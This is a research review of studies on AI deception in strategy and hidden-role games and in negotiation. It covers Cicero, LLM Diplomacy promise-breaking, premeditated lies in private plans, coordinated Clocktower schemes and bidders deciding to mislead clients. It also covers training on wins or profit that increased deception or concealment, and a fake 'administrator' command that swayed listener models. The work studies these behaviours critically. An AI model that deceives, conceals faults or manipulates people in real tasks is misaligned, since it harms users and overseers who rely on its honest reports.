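Human players suspected Cicero's messages of being lies about twice as often as messages from other people, even though Cicero broke fewer commitments. Their suspicions are weak evidence about Cicero's honesty, because the players were bad at spotting lies. Of the 162 messages from other people that they marked as lies, five were lies.

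The players also knew they were facing a program, and they could usually tell which opponents it controlled. On a scale from 0 to 1, their identifications scored 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end of the game. Some of their suspicion may have been distrust of a machine. They also lied to Cicero more often than to other people, in 273 messages (about 5.3% of those they sent to Cicero) compared with 45 (about 2.0% of those they sent to people).

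This distrust may also partly explain why Cicero was weak at persuasion. Both Cicero and people tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages, but Cicero succeeded with people only about half as often as other people did. Cicero may have been more convincing in the original league, where nobody knew about it. The persuasion figures are more reliable than those for broken commitments, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72.

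Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told USC Viterbi that Cicero's messages are "garbage" that repeats what Diplomacy players have said before and has no relation to what Cicero is doing. That fits the girlfriend message and the excuse to Russia, but it is too harsh for Cicero's promises about specific moves, since the detector found a contradiction in fewer than one message in 130.

### Did talking help Cicero win?

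Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of Cicero play 180 games against one another. In each game, only three of the seven copies could send messages. In a third of the games, those three wrote normally. In another third, only their messages about game actions got through. In the rest, they sent random messages from old human games.

The best of these conditions, the one limited to game actions, added only 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero's success against its own copies therefore depended little on the content of its messages, including whether they were true.

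Copies of Cicero rarely changed their moves at another player's suggestion, so a lie would have had little effect on them. People may respond differently. The experiment also can't rule out that deception helped in a particular game, such as 438141, where Cicero finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. But Cicero's strong tactical play would also explain that result, and Park and colleagues offer no comparison to support their claim that repeated deception helped it win.

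### Checking whether a lie would pay

Researchers can count broken commitments only once they know the final orders, which is too late to help a player who received a false promise. *Should I Trust You?* (by many of the same researchers) describes a method that looks for deceptive proposals before anyone moves, by estimating what each side would gain or lose if the listener followed the proposal and the proposer broke it.

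Suppose Austria offers to help Italy attack Turkey if Italy moves its army away from the Austrian border. The method uses Cicero's value function to estimate each side's expected score, and compares four possibilities.

| | Italy's score | Austria's score |
|---|---|---|
| Italy agrees, Austria keeps its word | 20 | 18 |
| Italy refuses, Austria helps anyway | 16 | 17 |
| Italy agrees, Austria attacks | 9 | 22 |
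| Italy refuses, Austria attacks | 14 | 15 |

Let x be the move that the proposer requests and y the move that it promises. Let x′ be what the listener would otherwise do and y′ what the proposer might do instead. With u_L for the listener's expected score and u_P for the proposer's, the method calculates three numbers:

- Bait = u_L(x, y) − u_L(x′, y), the listener's gain from accepting an honest offer. Here it is 20 − 16 = 4.
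- Switch = u_L(x, y) − u_L(x, y′), the listener's loss if the proposer breaks its word. Here it is 20 − 9 = 11.
- Edge = u_P(x, y′) − u_P(x′, y′), the proposer's gain from having fooled the listener. Here it is 22 − 15 = 7.

All three numbers are positive, so Austria's offer is attractive to Italy but dangerous to accept, because Austria would gain by breaking it. A neural network then uses these numbers and the wording of the message to determine whether to flag it.

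The researchers tested the method on human games from *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), in which players had marked their own lies. Among 1,000 messages containing 80 lies, it detected 19 lies (a recall of 0.238) and raised one false alarm (a precision of 0.950). Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose language model, detected 55% of the lies but flagged nearly half of all the messages, so fewer than one in ten of the messages it flagged were lies.

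Most of the lies the new method missed contained no explicit proposal for it to score. Correcting the translated proposals by hand raised its recall only to 0.300. In its single false alarm, Germany could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its promise. The method measures whether a player would gain by deceiving, which may also be true of an honest player.

On Meta's much larger collection of games, which includes human and Cicero players, the method flagged 1.4% of messages. Reviewers checked the flagged promises against the senders' orders and confirmed 72.7% of them. The results don't separate Cicero from people, so they don't show how often Cicero deceived other players.

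### Which charges hold up

The transcripts and the measured rates conflict less than the wording on either side suggests. If Cicero broke commitments in the league as often as it did with people in the later games, its 5,277 messages would have included about 40 broken commitments, or one per game. A search of the records would then turn up many examples, even though more than 99% of the messages contained no broken commitment that the detector could identify. This estimate is rough because the league had shorter turns and its players did not know about Cicero.

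The record supports the charge that Cicero sometimes deceived people in the behavioral sense, and the North Sea case is the clearest example. It also contradicts the strongest claims in Cicero's favor. Lewis wrote that all of Cicero's messages matched its current plans, but the paper he co-wrote says some did not. "Largely honest" fairly describes Cicero's explicit promises about moves, but not its invented personal details, its excuses for past attacks or its silence toward a player it is about to attack.

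The survey's description of Cicero as an "expert liar" is much harder to defend. Cicero persuaded people about half as often as human players did, aroused more suspicion, and broke fewer commitments per message. The transcripts also do not establish that it planned a deception over several messages.

It is less certain whether Cicero deceived people systematically, and a low rate of broken promises can't settle the question. Kramár's Learned Deviator kept more than 99% of its contracts but broke the others when it stood to gain. Cicero's planning also favors breaking a promise when the gain is large. Researchers could test whether its broken promises follow the same pattern by calculating what Cicero gained and its partner lost from each one, much as the counterfactual method does for proposals.

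## Language models in games of lying, played as released

Pluribus, DeepNash and Cicero learned their games through practice against themselves, records of human play, or both. Newer experiments use a general-purpose language model, such as GPT or Claude, as its developer released it, with no further training for the game. The experimenter puts the rules and a role into the model's prompt (the text it responds to) and asks it for messages and moves. The model's network doesn't change between games, so a lie that wins one game doesn't make lying more likely in the next.

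When a language model is played as released, any deception comes from its earlier training or from the prompt. The training text contains a lot of human lying, along with strategy guides for popular games. Developers usually train their models further to follow instructions and avoid false statements, and then the prompt tells the model to win. The poker program Pluribus, by contrast, bluffed because bluffs had earned chips in its practice games. A released model that lies may only be imitating players in its training text, so its lies are weaker evidence that lying helps a player win.

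### Promises in Diplomacy

A language model can play Diplomacy without special training if the board is described to it in text. Duffy, Paech and colleagues built free software that does this for *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2026). The software lists the enemies and supply centers near each of the model's units, along with every legal order. The model also keeps a private diary and rates every other power on a scale from enemy to ally. A model with 24 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, can finish a game for about $1.

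In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 scored highest. Duffy and colleagues also measured how well four models kept their promises, using eight games per model and two copies of GPT-4o as judges.

1. The first judge reads France's messages, picks out the promises and sorts them into four kinds: not to attack, to stay neutral, to join an attack, and to support another player's units.
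2. If it finds several possible promises, it keeps the one it is most confident about.
3. The second judge compares that promise with the orders France gives next. An order that contradicts the promise breaks it, and so does a failure to act on it.

| Model | Not to attack | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support | All promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 35.2% |
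| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% | about 44% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | about 46% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51.2% |

The table shows the share of promises that each model broke. The totals for Qwen3 and Mistral Small follow from the other columns and the number of promises of each kind. These rates are much higher than Cicero's, which was below 1%, but Cicero's was a share of all messages, including the many that promised nothing.

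All four models broke most of their promises to attack or support, but far fewer of their promises to stay out of the way. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models keep promises that require little sacrifice and break those that limit their freedom. Mistakes could also explain the difference, and probably account for some of the broken promises. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but a promise of support requires one exact order, written correctly, on the right turn. Models in the main test wrote invalid orders 6% to 14% of the time.

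Promises not to attack are more informative, because breaking one usually takes a move against the partner. Kimi K2 broke about half of these, and Gemini fewer than one in five. Models tend to break promises of joint attacks, which made up 48% of Kimi K2's promises but only 25% of Gemini's. With its own mix of promises but Gemini's rate of breaking each kind, Kimi K2 would have broken about 40% overall. The difference in mix therefore explains roughly a third of the gap between the two models' overall rates, and Kimi K2's higher rates of breaking each kind explain the rest.

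The judges are only moderately reliable. Three runs of GPT-4o agreed on 84% of a sample of 50 messages, but they could have made the same mistakes because all three used the same model.

Every's *AI Diplomacy*, a 2025 article that launched a public version of the game, reports that the best players lied the most. It describes o3 scheming against other models, while Claude often preferred peace to victory. But o3 was not among the four models whose promises Duffy and colleagues tracked. In their main test, other powers rated o3 favorably even when its army was large, which would fit either a loyal ally or a very good liar. When the researchers turned off messages, o3's lead over Kimi K2 grew from an insignificant 0.65 points to 3.1. They suspect that good relations had lowered o3's score by making it reluctant to take its allies' territory.

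Duffy and colleagues also tested lying directly. They set up a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, told the model playing Turkey which method of persuasion to use, and counted how often another power's attitude toward Turkey improved. Lies worked about 11% of the time. Sincere apologies also did fairly well, but appeals to reason, fairness and empathy achieved almost nothing. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey worked 31% of the time. Because the prompt told Turkey to lie, this experiment measures how gullible the listeners were. All the listeners were copies of one small model, Mistral Small.

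### Hidden roles

In some games, certain roles require lying. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower between language models. A few players are evil and know who their teammates are. The rest are good, and each knows only their own role. The evil leader, the Demon, kills someone each night. Each day all the players vote on whom to execute, and the good team wins if the Demon is executed. Many roles have a special power, such as learning about other players.

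In one game, copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played the evil team and copies of Claude Opus 5.5 the good one.

1. The Demon, whose name in the game was Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who the evil players might be.
2. Alex, another evil player, was the Baron, whose power helps the evil team even after his death. He privately suggested that Harper accuse him. He pointed out that if the good team had an Undertaker, who learns the role of an executed player, the execution would make Harper look honest.
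3. Harper accused Alex, and the good players executed him.
4. The Undertaker learned that Alex had been the Baron and told everyone that Harper's information was real.
5. Harper became the most trusted player at the table and went on killing good players at night until evil won.

Harper's accusation was true, but the explanation of how Harper knew was a lie, and the good team made that lie more believable by checking the accusation. Alex also explained in advance, in a message, what the others would come to believe and how that would help. Neither Pluribus nor Cicero left a similar record, so Alex comes closer than either to the high end of the scale in *From Hallucination to Scheming*.

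In a second game, Claude Opus 5.5 played an evil character who would secretly become the Demon if the current Demon died. It joined the players demanding the current Demon's execution, and proposed that if the game continued afterward, the Saint, a good player whose execution makes the evil team win, should die next. The Saint agreed. In its private reasoning, the model noted that the good players would have no way to know about the succession.

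These are Patel's favorite examples, and he gives no count of how often such schemes occurred or failed. His ratings cover all the games, but they measure more than lying. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Under the standard formula it should win

1 / (1 + 10^(−430/400)) = 92%

of games between them. Each model has a single rating, however, and a model can raise it by catching liars as well as by lying.

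None of Patel's games included people. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) compared language models with people at Mafia, a simpler game in which a secret pair of killers tries to survive the other players' votes. They ran 35 games between copies of GPT-4o and took transcripts of 28 games between people from an earlier study. GPT-4 Turbo then read each transcript, with the roles removed, and guessed who the two killers were. It correctly named at least one killer 52% of the time in the models' games and 59% of the time in the human games. Random guesses would have scored 38% and 40%, respectively.

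The evidence is too weak to support Kao and colleagues' conclusion that the models deceive better than people do. The percentages come from 111 and 87 partial transcripts, with several taken from each game. Even if all the transcripts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, larger than the difference itself. On the fourth day of play, the detector did better on the models' games than on the human ones, though few games were left by then.

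The two sets of transcripts are also very different. The models wrote nearly 70 times as much text as the people, whom the earlier study had recruited online. The models wrote about 270 messages per game, averaging 110 words, while the people wrote about 73, averaging 6 words. Since one model played both killers and bystanders, every player in a game wrote in the same style, which could hide a killer even if the model had no skill at deception.

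Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, studied the form deception takes in 1,100 text-based games of Among Us. Copies of the model Llama 3.2 played crew members, who had tasks to finish, and impostors, who secretly killed crew members. Another model sorted the deceptive statements, labeling 91.2% as equivocation (vague or noncommittal language) and only 2.2% as outright falsehoods. Starace's game character had relied on misdirection about as heavily.

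Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages open lies but still allows vagueness. Llama 3.2 may instead simply have been vague in general, since about 98% of what the agents said in meetings, whichever side they were on, was a suggestion or instruction, such as a proposal to check a room. The researchers found more equivocation in games with more ejections and interpreted this as a response to suspicion, but those games also have more meetings and therefore more talk. No type of deception predicted winning. The Clocktower models, by contrast, invented whole identities, which may reflect two years of progress or only the fact that Clocktower makes every player claim a role.

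### Whether the lie was planned

Researchers studying Cicero had to guess from transcripts whether a broken promise was a lie or a change of mind. A language model can write down its plan before acting, although the written plan may not match what determines its behavior. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) let models in a simulated nuclear crisis signal one intention in public and then act on another, and reports that they used this to deceive and intimidate. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how often models planned this kind of deception.

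The researchers had five copies of a model play each of six simple games, for ten rounds at a time. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan that included the action it intended to take and what it would tell the others. It then announced an action publicly, and chose what to do after hearing all the announcements. An agent broke its commitment if its action differed from its announcement. The researchers counted the break as premeditated if the private plan had already differed from the announcement.

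In the table, the first figure is the share of announcements that agents broke, and the figure in parentheses is the share of those breaks that were premeditated.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% (over 99%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (over 99%) |
| El Farol Bar | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (over 99%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
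| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Public Goods | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Overall, the agents broke about 49% of their announcements, and they had already planned about 79% of those breaks. No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude never broke an announcement in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group and misleading the others gains nothing. The paper reports GPT-5.2's rate of premeditation in El Farol as above 96% in its introduction but only 32% in its detailed results.

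The payoffs explain GPT-5.2's low figure in the Volunteer's Dilemma. One player has to volunteer, at no gain, or everyone who didn't volunteer loses 5. An agent that sincerely offers to volunteer and then hears another player offer can earn 1 by dropping out. France moved into the Channel after the same kind of change of mind. GPT-5.2 also dropped out more often as the rounds went on, rising from 10% of announcements in the first round to about a third.

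Premeditated lies were not always useful, as the Diner's Dilemma shows best. Five agents split a bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 to the person eating it and costs 8, and the cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Switching to the expensive dish adds 5 in enjoyment and only (8 − 2)/5 = 1.2 to an agent's share of the bill, so the agent gains by switching whatever the others order. But if all five order the expensive dish, each ends up with 10 − 8 = 2, whereas each would have had 5 − 2 = 3 if all had ordered the cheap one. An agent also saves 1.2 for every other diner it talks into the cheap dish. It can therefore profit from saying it will order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one, provided somebody believes the lie.

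Copies of GPT-5.2 tried to deceive one another with this lie round after round, but none believed it. They all ordered the expensive dish and earned exactly 2 each time. They rated one another's trustworthiness at 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 5. Copies of Claude told the same lie in the first round, then mostly said they would order the expensive dish and did, earning the same payoff.

Llama's copies announced that they would order the expensive dish, then ordered the cheap one, and earned almost 3 each. In El Farol, where going to a bar is fun only if fewer than half the group goes, they announced that they would go and then stayed home. The announcement might discourage others from going, but that doesn't help an agent that never goes. Llama stated these contradictions in its private plans, so they count as premeditated deception in the experiment, even though they didn't benefit the agent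 that made them. A definition of deception that requires a purpose would probably exclude them.

In mixed groups, some models scored much higher than others. One Claude agent dining with four Llama agents averaged 5.99 to their 1.95, and a single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 to their 2.62. Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating announcements as commitments while the other models treat them as non-binding. But the four Claude agents had a deception rate of only 14%, while four GPT-5.2 agents had a rate of 79% and took less from Llama. Most of what Llama lost to Claude must therefore have another cause, probably Llama's habit of ordering the cheap dish even when others say they won't.

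The prompts also made planned lies more likely. They told agents to maximize their outcome and asked separately what they would do and what they would say, which practically suggested that the two could differ. Agents then saw their own plan again before announcing and before acting, so some may have followed it only because they were shown it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their premeditation rate is self-reported.

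### Choosing to be the liar

A model assigned the role of the Demon can't play well without lying, so its lies reveal little about how willing it is to lie otherwise. In *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, five players secretly choose their roles at the start of each mission. They can be cooperators, who help the group, or defectors, who sabotage it while trying to avoid suspicion. Twelve models played more than 1,000 games.

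Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to cooperate 95% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 20%. Yet when Claude did defect, it was the most successful saboteur. Skill at deception is evidently separate from willingness to deceive, and a win rate in a game with assigned roles measures only the skill.

Olson and colleagues set the points so that defectors could expect to score more than cooperators, to compensate for the risk of getting caught. This gave a model a reason to defect even if it was only following the instructions and playing for a high score.

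They also raise a more general problem with games. Players enter what game designers call a "magic circle", in which ordinary social rules don't apply, and a model that recognizes a game may behave in ways it never would elsewhere. Their own game has ten versions with the same rules but different stories, and the story greatly changed how some models behaved. Gemma 3 27B cooperated every time when the players were insurance staff, but only 12% of the time when they were police officers. Claude cooperated at least 98% of the time in eight versions, but only 76% in the fantasy version, the one most obviously a game, and 74% in a version about criminals, where defecting means helping undercover police. The magic circle explains little about Gemini's behavior, since it defected in most games whatever the story.

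### Models against people

So Long Sucker is a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950 so that nobody can win without eventually betraying an ally. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (2026) describes games between language models and then a public version in which one person played against three models.

Gemini 3 Flash won 70% of the longest games, often with the same trick. It offered to keep an ally's chips safe in an "alliance bank", promised to return them later, and then announced that the bank had closed. The write-up's claim that Gemini never technically lied is too generous. In one private note, Gemini planned to join Blue in eliminating Yellow and then betray Blue, while publicly telling Yellow that they could both win. The write-up reports 107 contradictions of this kind between the models' private notes and public messages.

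When four copies of Gemini played one another, the bank never appeared in 16 games. The copies talked about taking turns instead, and each won about a quarter of the time. Tests in which every player is the same model can therefore miss deception that appears when the opponents change. This is a problem for much of the research on released models, including most of the figures from *When Agents Lie*.

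Playing against the models, people won 535 of the 605 games they finished (88.4%), whereas equally skilled players would have won 25%. Gemini 3 Flash's win rate fell to 3.7%. References to its bank scheme were rare, with the phrase appearing seven times in 607 games.

The models wore one another down while the person waited, which is a simpler explanation for people's success than an ability to see through lies that fool machines. When a model captured a pile of chips and could eliminate another player's pieces, it chose another model's 86% of the time. Choosing at random among two models and one person would give 67%.

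Some of the human advantage may come from losing players quitting, since only about one in ten of the games that people opened reached an end. The write-up's evidence against this is that people had been eliminated in just 0.7% of the games they abandoned after at least one turn. But nobody had been eliminated in 98% of those abandoned games, and a player can see defeat coming well before being eliminated.

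A reader of *So Long Sucker*, the designer's own post about the games between models, made the more basic objection that the game requires betrayal but doesn't necessarily require deception. A player could offer deals that include a stated chance of betrayal and win by making better trades than anyone else. The models' poor results against people therefore don't show that they lied badly. All six models also dated from 2025 or earlier, so they were older than the ones that schemed in Clocktower.

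## Language models trained to win: does victory select for deceit?

A released model's lies may be mere imitation, so to test whether winning itself favors deception, researchers have to let wins and losses change the model, or at least its strategy, and then check whether it deceives more. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 did this with contract bids, hidden-role games, haggling and advertising. Some form of deception usually increased, but it often isn't clear that the deception caused the wins.

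### Bidding for a contract

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents compete for contracts. In one of their 50 scenarios, a clothing brand wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder is a junior developer who charges at least $3,500 but needs 21 days. The other is a senior architect who needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Each bidder fails one requirement and so has a reason to misstate its price or speed.

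A third model plays the client. It is shown what the bidders write but not their true costs and schedules, and it judges them partly on whether they promise to meet the requirements. The contest ends when the client chooses, and nobody has to build the shop, so a false promise hurts a bidder only if it makes the client suspicious.

The agents' networks never change in this experiment. Each agent instead revises a written strategy:

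1. It bids under its current instructions and sees its opponent's statements and the result.
2. It writes an analysis of why it won or lost.
3. It rewrites its instructions and competes again.

Ying and colleagues compared three versions of this loop. In the neutral version, agents could change their approach however they liked. The honesty-guided prompt told them not to lie, because getting caught would ruin their reputation. The deception-guided prompt told them to win "at all costs."

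A separate model then compared every statement with the bidder's true profile. The researchers used its findings to calculate deception rate (the share of sessions with at least one false claim), deception intensity (the average number of distinct false claims per session) and deception density (the share of the agent's turns with a false claim). The table shows these measures before and after a neutral rewrite, when the prompt did not mention lying.

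| Model | Contests won | Deception rate | Deception intensity | Deception density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 3.46 → 3.92 | 64% → 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 3.62 → 3.74 | 52% → 68% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 3.26 → 3.64 | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 3.06 → 3.54 | 54% → 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 3.54 → 3.78 | 44% → 56% |
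| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 3.02 → 3.42 | 40% → 60% |

After the rewrite, every model won more often and deceived more by all three measures. But the agents had already been making false claims in most sessions before it. On average, the rewrite added about one false claim for every three sessions, while the win rate rose from 6% to 37%. DeepSeek had the largest increase in deceptive turns but the smallest increase in wins. Something other than extra lying probably accounts for much of the improvement.

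The "before" figures are also a doubtful baseline. They match the results of a version in which each bidder sent a single message and the client seldom chose anyone. No model won more than 10% of those contests as the first bidder or 4% as the second. In the version with several rounds of debate, one of the two bidders always won. The agents learned from five-round sessions, so if the "after" contests also had several rounds, part of the gain came from the change of format. If each session has only one message, the deception rate and the deception density should be equal by definition, yet Qwen's are 88% and 52%.

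Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy," a term from biology for a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. Their experiment can't establish that, because each agent rewrote its strategy only once. Testing the claim would require running the experiment for many generations and introducing a few honest bidders into a population of deceivers.

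The comparison of the three versions is smaller, with three models and ten scenarios, and its prompts explicitly allowed lying. Deception-guided Kimi won 90% of its contests, but honesty-guided Gemini won all of its own. Honesty-guided Gemini and Kimi lied in only about 40% of their turns, but they made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after neutral evolution. Ying and colleagues think the honesty-guided agents made up for lying less by arguing harder, because their deception intensity was high, but the researchers' formula for intensity counts false claims. These agents won after a prompt told them to be honest, but they still made false claims, so the experiment doesn't show how well a truthful bidder would do.

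It does provide good evidence that the lies were deliberate. In written reflections after neutral evolution, Gemini explicitly chose deception in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. The agents recognized all of their deceptive statements when the researchers asked them to assess what they had said. After deception-guided evolution, Gemini recognized only 67% and Qwen 70%. Kimi described one misleading claim as "bluffing," a standard practice in competitive bargaining. An agent that writes down a decision to mislead the client to win is near the high end of the scale in *From Hallucination to Scheming*.

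### Why a win teaches so little

Reinforcement learning changes the network itself, as it did for DeepNash and AlphaStar. Recent studies of hidden-role games use a method called group relative policy optimization. The model plays from the same starting point several times, and each game gets a score relative to the others:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

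Suppose the model plays a deal eight times, wins twice, and gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each win gets a normalized score of about 1.7 and each loss about −0.6. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the winning games more likely, and everything it wrote in the losing games less likely.

Training on wins and losses rewards a player's blunders when teammates rescue the game and penalizes its good lies when an ally loses it. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models this way on six games, with one trained player among fixed opponents and teammates. In Werewolf, a relative of Mafia, the average reward reached 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38. In One Night Werewolf, it ended about where it started.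 In Avalon, where hidden evil players try to sabotage a series of missions, it rose only from 0.23 to 0.39. Secret Hitler, whose elections and policies leave clearer evidence of who is on which side, had the highest final reward, 0.63.

The model did learn steadily from wins alone in one deceptive role, the evil Assassin in Avalon. Even after the good side completes its missions, the Assassin can still win by correctly naming Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil, so most of the reward depends on a single guess. The trained Assassin wrote shorter and shorter messages, often just brief agreement, and focused on the final guess. Training on wins therefore favored keeping quiet, which may help an evil player stay hidden but involves much less active deception than the role allows.

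Zhang and colleagues got better results by rewarding two skills that help win the game. For social reading, the model wrote down its guesses about hidden roles, and the software compared them with the truth. For social influence, the software checked whether the other players' later votes moved in the direction the model intended. The full reward was

a × reading + b × influence + c × useful events − penalties,

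where a, b and c are weights and a useful event might be the removal of an enemy. The penalties covered badly formatted answers and illegally revealing secret information. Winning was not part of the reward, but wins increased anyway, from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf and from almost nothing to around 70% in Avalon.

The influence reward can train deception almost directly. In One Night Werewolf, the Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf survives. Zhang and colleagues rewarded a Minion when other players voted for a non-werewolf of its choice, so it succeeded by leading them to suspect someone it knew was not the werewolf. After training, votes for the chosen target rose by 28.7% for DeepSeek-7B and the werewolf team's win rate rose by 48%. For Qwen3-4B, the increases were only 2.1% and 4.1%. This experiment shows that models can learn to mislead a group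 when rewarded for it, but because the researchers chose that goal, it is little evidence of whether models would discover the tactic from wins alone. Zhang and colleagues measured votes but did not check whether the Minion's statements were true. They tested the trained model against unfamiliar opponents only on the good side, whose job is to find the liars, and it won 72% to 96% of those games.

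Earlier projects also shaped the training signal. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), for example, describes a Werewolf model that learned to deceive and to detect deception by training on responses collected in games among several agents.

### Accusations that nobody can disprove

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, successfully trained a model with a reward for winning. They first had Qwen3-4B, a small model, imitate stronger models' turns from games those models had won. They then used reinforcement learning on three hidden-role games, with a reward for winning and a penalty for unreadable answers. The trained model controlled one player, and a much stronger model, Gemma-3-27B, played the other side.

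Against Gemma, the model's win rate in these games rose from 33% to 57% after imitation and to 81% after reinforcement learning. In three related games it had never practiced, its win rate rose from 39% to 40% and then to 54% after the same two stages. The imitation stage may explain why this training worked when Zhang's win-only training mostly failed, though neither team tested this. A model that already wins half its games gets more useful comparisons between wins and losses.

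Because the model played both sides, He and colleagues could see what winning selected for in each. Winning selected for openness on the majority side, which has to find the hidden players. In Werewolf, the Seer, who learns one player's identity each night, revealed this information in 35% of speeches after imitation and 63% after reinforcement learning. The villagers also voted together much more often after reinforcement learning.

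Training changed the kind of deception hidden players used. Another model, which was not told the stage of training, labeled each speech. The share of hidden players' speeches that accused someone they knew to be innocent rose from 22% after imitation to 34% after 180 training steps and 40% after 240. Over the same period, statements they knew to be false fell from 13% to 8% and then 7%. He and colleagues suggest that training shifted the model toward claims that the game's record cannot refute. A player who lies about an earlier vote can be caught immediately, while a claim like "his behavior seems suspicious" is hard to disprove.

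The fall in false statements partly depends on which games the researchers counted. They left out Undercover, where most players share a secret word and the hidden players have a related one. The trained hidden players often copied other players' descriptions of the shared word, and did so in half of their speeches at 180 training steps. These copied descriptions are false statements about the hidden player's own word, and are hard for anyone else to check.

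It is less clear that the accusations won games. The hidden side's win rate against Gemma rose from 52% to 74% over the first 180 steps, then fell to 64% by step 240, although false accusations had become more common. Against Qwen3.8-27B, which the model had never faced in training, the hidden side won 37.5% of games both before training and after 180 steps. The majority side's improvement did carry over to Qwen, where its win rate rose from 41% to 57%. The model seems to have learned to fool Gemma in particular, while its honest teamwork helped against both opponents.

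### Training for profit and popularity

Bargaining gives a model more informative feedback than a win or a loss, because every deal has a price. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer with the reward

(budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|.

If the budget is $50, the seller's cost is $30 and they agree on $35, the buyer's reward is 15/20 = 0.75. Before training, the model usually opened with an offer close to its whole budget. It soon learned to open very low, and for a while many negotiations failed. It then learned to persuade sellers while still offering little.

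The reward has no term for honesty. In the researchers' example of a valid turn, a buyer with a $50 budget privately notes that it could afford $40, then tells the seller it "can only do $35." By Carson's account, this might not be a lie between two hardened negotiators, but it would mislead a shopkeeper who took it literally.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) measured honesty in bargaining between a buyer and a seller. Each had a private price limit, and they exchanged messages and offers for up to six rounds. A judge that knew both limits scored honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being fully helpful, even against the agent's own interest. In several configurations, training Qwen3-8B on bargaining profit made it better at getting good deals and less honest. Training buyer and seller together favored sellers and reduced the total gain from trade.

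Dishonesty did not bring high profits to models without this training. The researchers tested five of them in negotiations where the seller knew the buyer's limit but the buyer did not know the seller's. The sellers scored only 1.0 to 1.3 for honesty, close to the judge's description of misleading but technically true statements. Yet they captured less than half of the available gain, apparently because they opened with softer offers and conceded more. So the fall in honesty and rise in profit after training do not necessarily mean that lying increased profit. A tougher bargainer may simply make more misleading claims.

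*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) had simulated customers, voters and social media users choose between two messages from a language model, then trained the model on the messages they chose. Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons. After training, for instance, Llama's sales pitches beat the original model's about 56% of the time, but the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%.

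El and Zou report this as a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, which is correct in relative terms, but an extra 0.3% of pitches can't explain a gain of six percentage points. Under one training method, the share of Qwen's pitches that misrepresented the product rose by 57%, from 0.91% to 1.43%, with almost no improvement in sales. Training on popular messages did make the models less truthful, even though their prompts told them to stay truthful. But the misrepresentations look more like a by-product of a livelier sales style than the reason customers preferred it.

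### Carry-over to other tasks

He and colleagues also tested directly whether training on games changes a model's honesty outside those games. They used AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in the zipper of a product it is selling. The table shows how Qwen3-4B responded in 290 of these conversations at each stage of its training.

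| Stage | Truthful | Partly deceptive | Outright false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 steps | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Reinforcement learning on games reduced outright falsehoods by about 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 23), but in nearly all of those conversations the model gave partly deceptive answers instead of truthful ones, concealing the problem or avoiding the question. The small change in truthful answers was not statistically significant. A test that counted only false statements would therefore have shown the model becoming more honest.

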